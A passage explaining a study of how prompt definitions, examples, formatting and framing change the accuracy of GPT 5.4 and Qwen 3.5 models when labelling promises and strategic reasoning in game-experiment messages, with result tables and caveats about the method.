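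In one task, the models decided whether a message from a group game contained a promise or empty talk. In the other two, they rated the strategic thinking in messages from a voting game and from coordination games. The rating follows a theory in which a level-0 player does not reason about the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

The table shows how often GPT 5.4 agreed with the human label, in percent:

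| Task | One-line definitions | One-line definitions and examples | Full codebook text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| Strategic level, voting game | 47.4 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Strategic level, coordination games | 49.6 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

Çelebi and Penczynski summarize the last column as 82% to 88% agreement across four models, but this is the range for GPT 5.4 alone. The other three models, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano and the 397-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, scored between 68% and 87% with the same prompts.

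Even the one-line prompts are well specified by Pecher and colleagues' standard. But a request to rate strategic thinking from 0 to 3 doesn't specify that the ratings should follow the definitions from game theory. A model could reasonably rate how clever each message sounds instead, and it would get many labels wrong. As with naming the target in data analysis, the prompt lacked information about what the user wanted to measure. More reasoning did not reliably make up for that. With one-line definitions, a high reasoning setting lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points on the voting game and raised it by 19.7 on the coordination games. With the full text, the high setting made no significant difference.

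The full text barely helped with promises because the model already had a rough concept of one. The 21 worked examples did help, perhaps because they showed what the human annotators counted as a promise. Extra text lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy on promises from 70.5% to 66.2%, and the smaller models generally did best with full definitions and little background. Yang and colleagues likewise found that a prompt can list too many requirements.

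Çelebi and Penczynski then changed the presentation without changing the definitions. They varied the formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the framing, which was a sentence naming the type of experiment, a role such as behavioural economist, or both. The replies had a fixed structure from which a program could read the label directly, so unscorable answers can explain little of the result. These are the numbers of comparisons in which accuracy changed significantly, added up over the four models:

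| Change | With one-line definitions | With the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Framing | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

The changes went in different directions, so no format or role was reliably better. With the full text, three of the four framing effects were gains of about 3 points for GPT 5.4. All three came from the sentence naming the type of experiment, which arguably adds information. Without examples, translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point in all four models. Çelebi and Penczynski used a strict threshold for significance, so their counts may miss some small real effects.

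Their setting is close to a best case. The messages came from games with fixed rules, and the codebooks were unusually precise. They also scored the models only on messages that two human annotators had labelled the same way, which leaves out many of the hardest ones. On promises, the annotators' agreement before they resolved their differences was only 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

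Çelebi and Penczynski suggest testing a prompt by rewording it. If the results change, the prompt probably lacks information the model needs. Stable results are weaker evidence that the prompt is adequate, because a model can misread the categories in the same way every time. With one-line definitions, only one of 12 formatting changes significantly affected GPT 5.4-nano, yet it got only about 53% of the strategic levels right, compared with about 70% with the full text.
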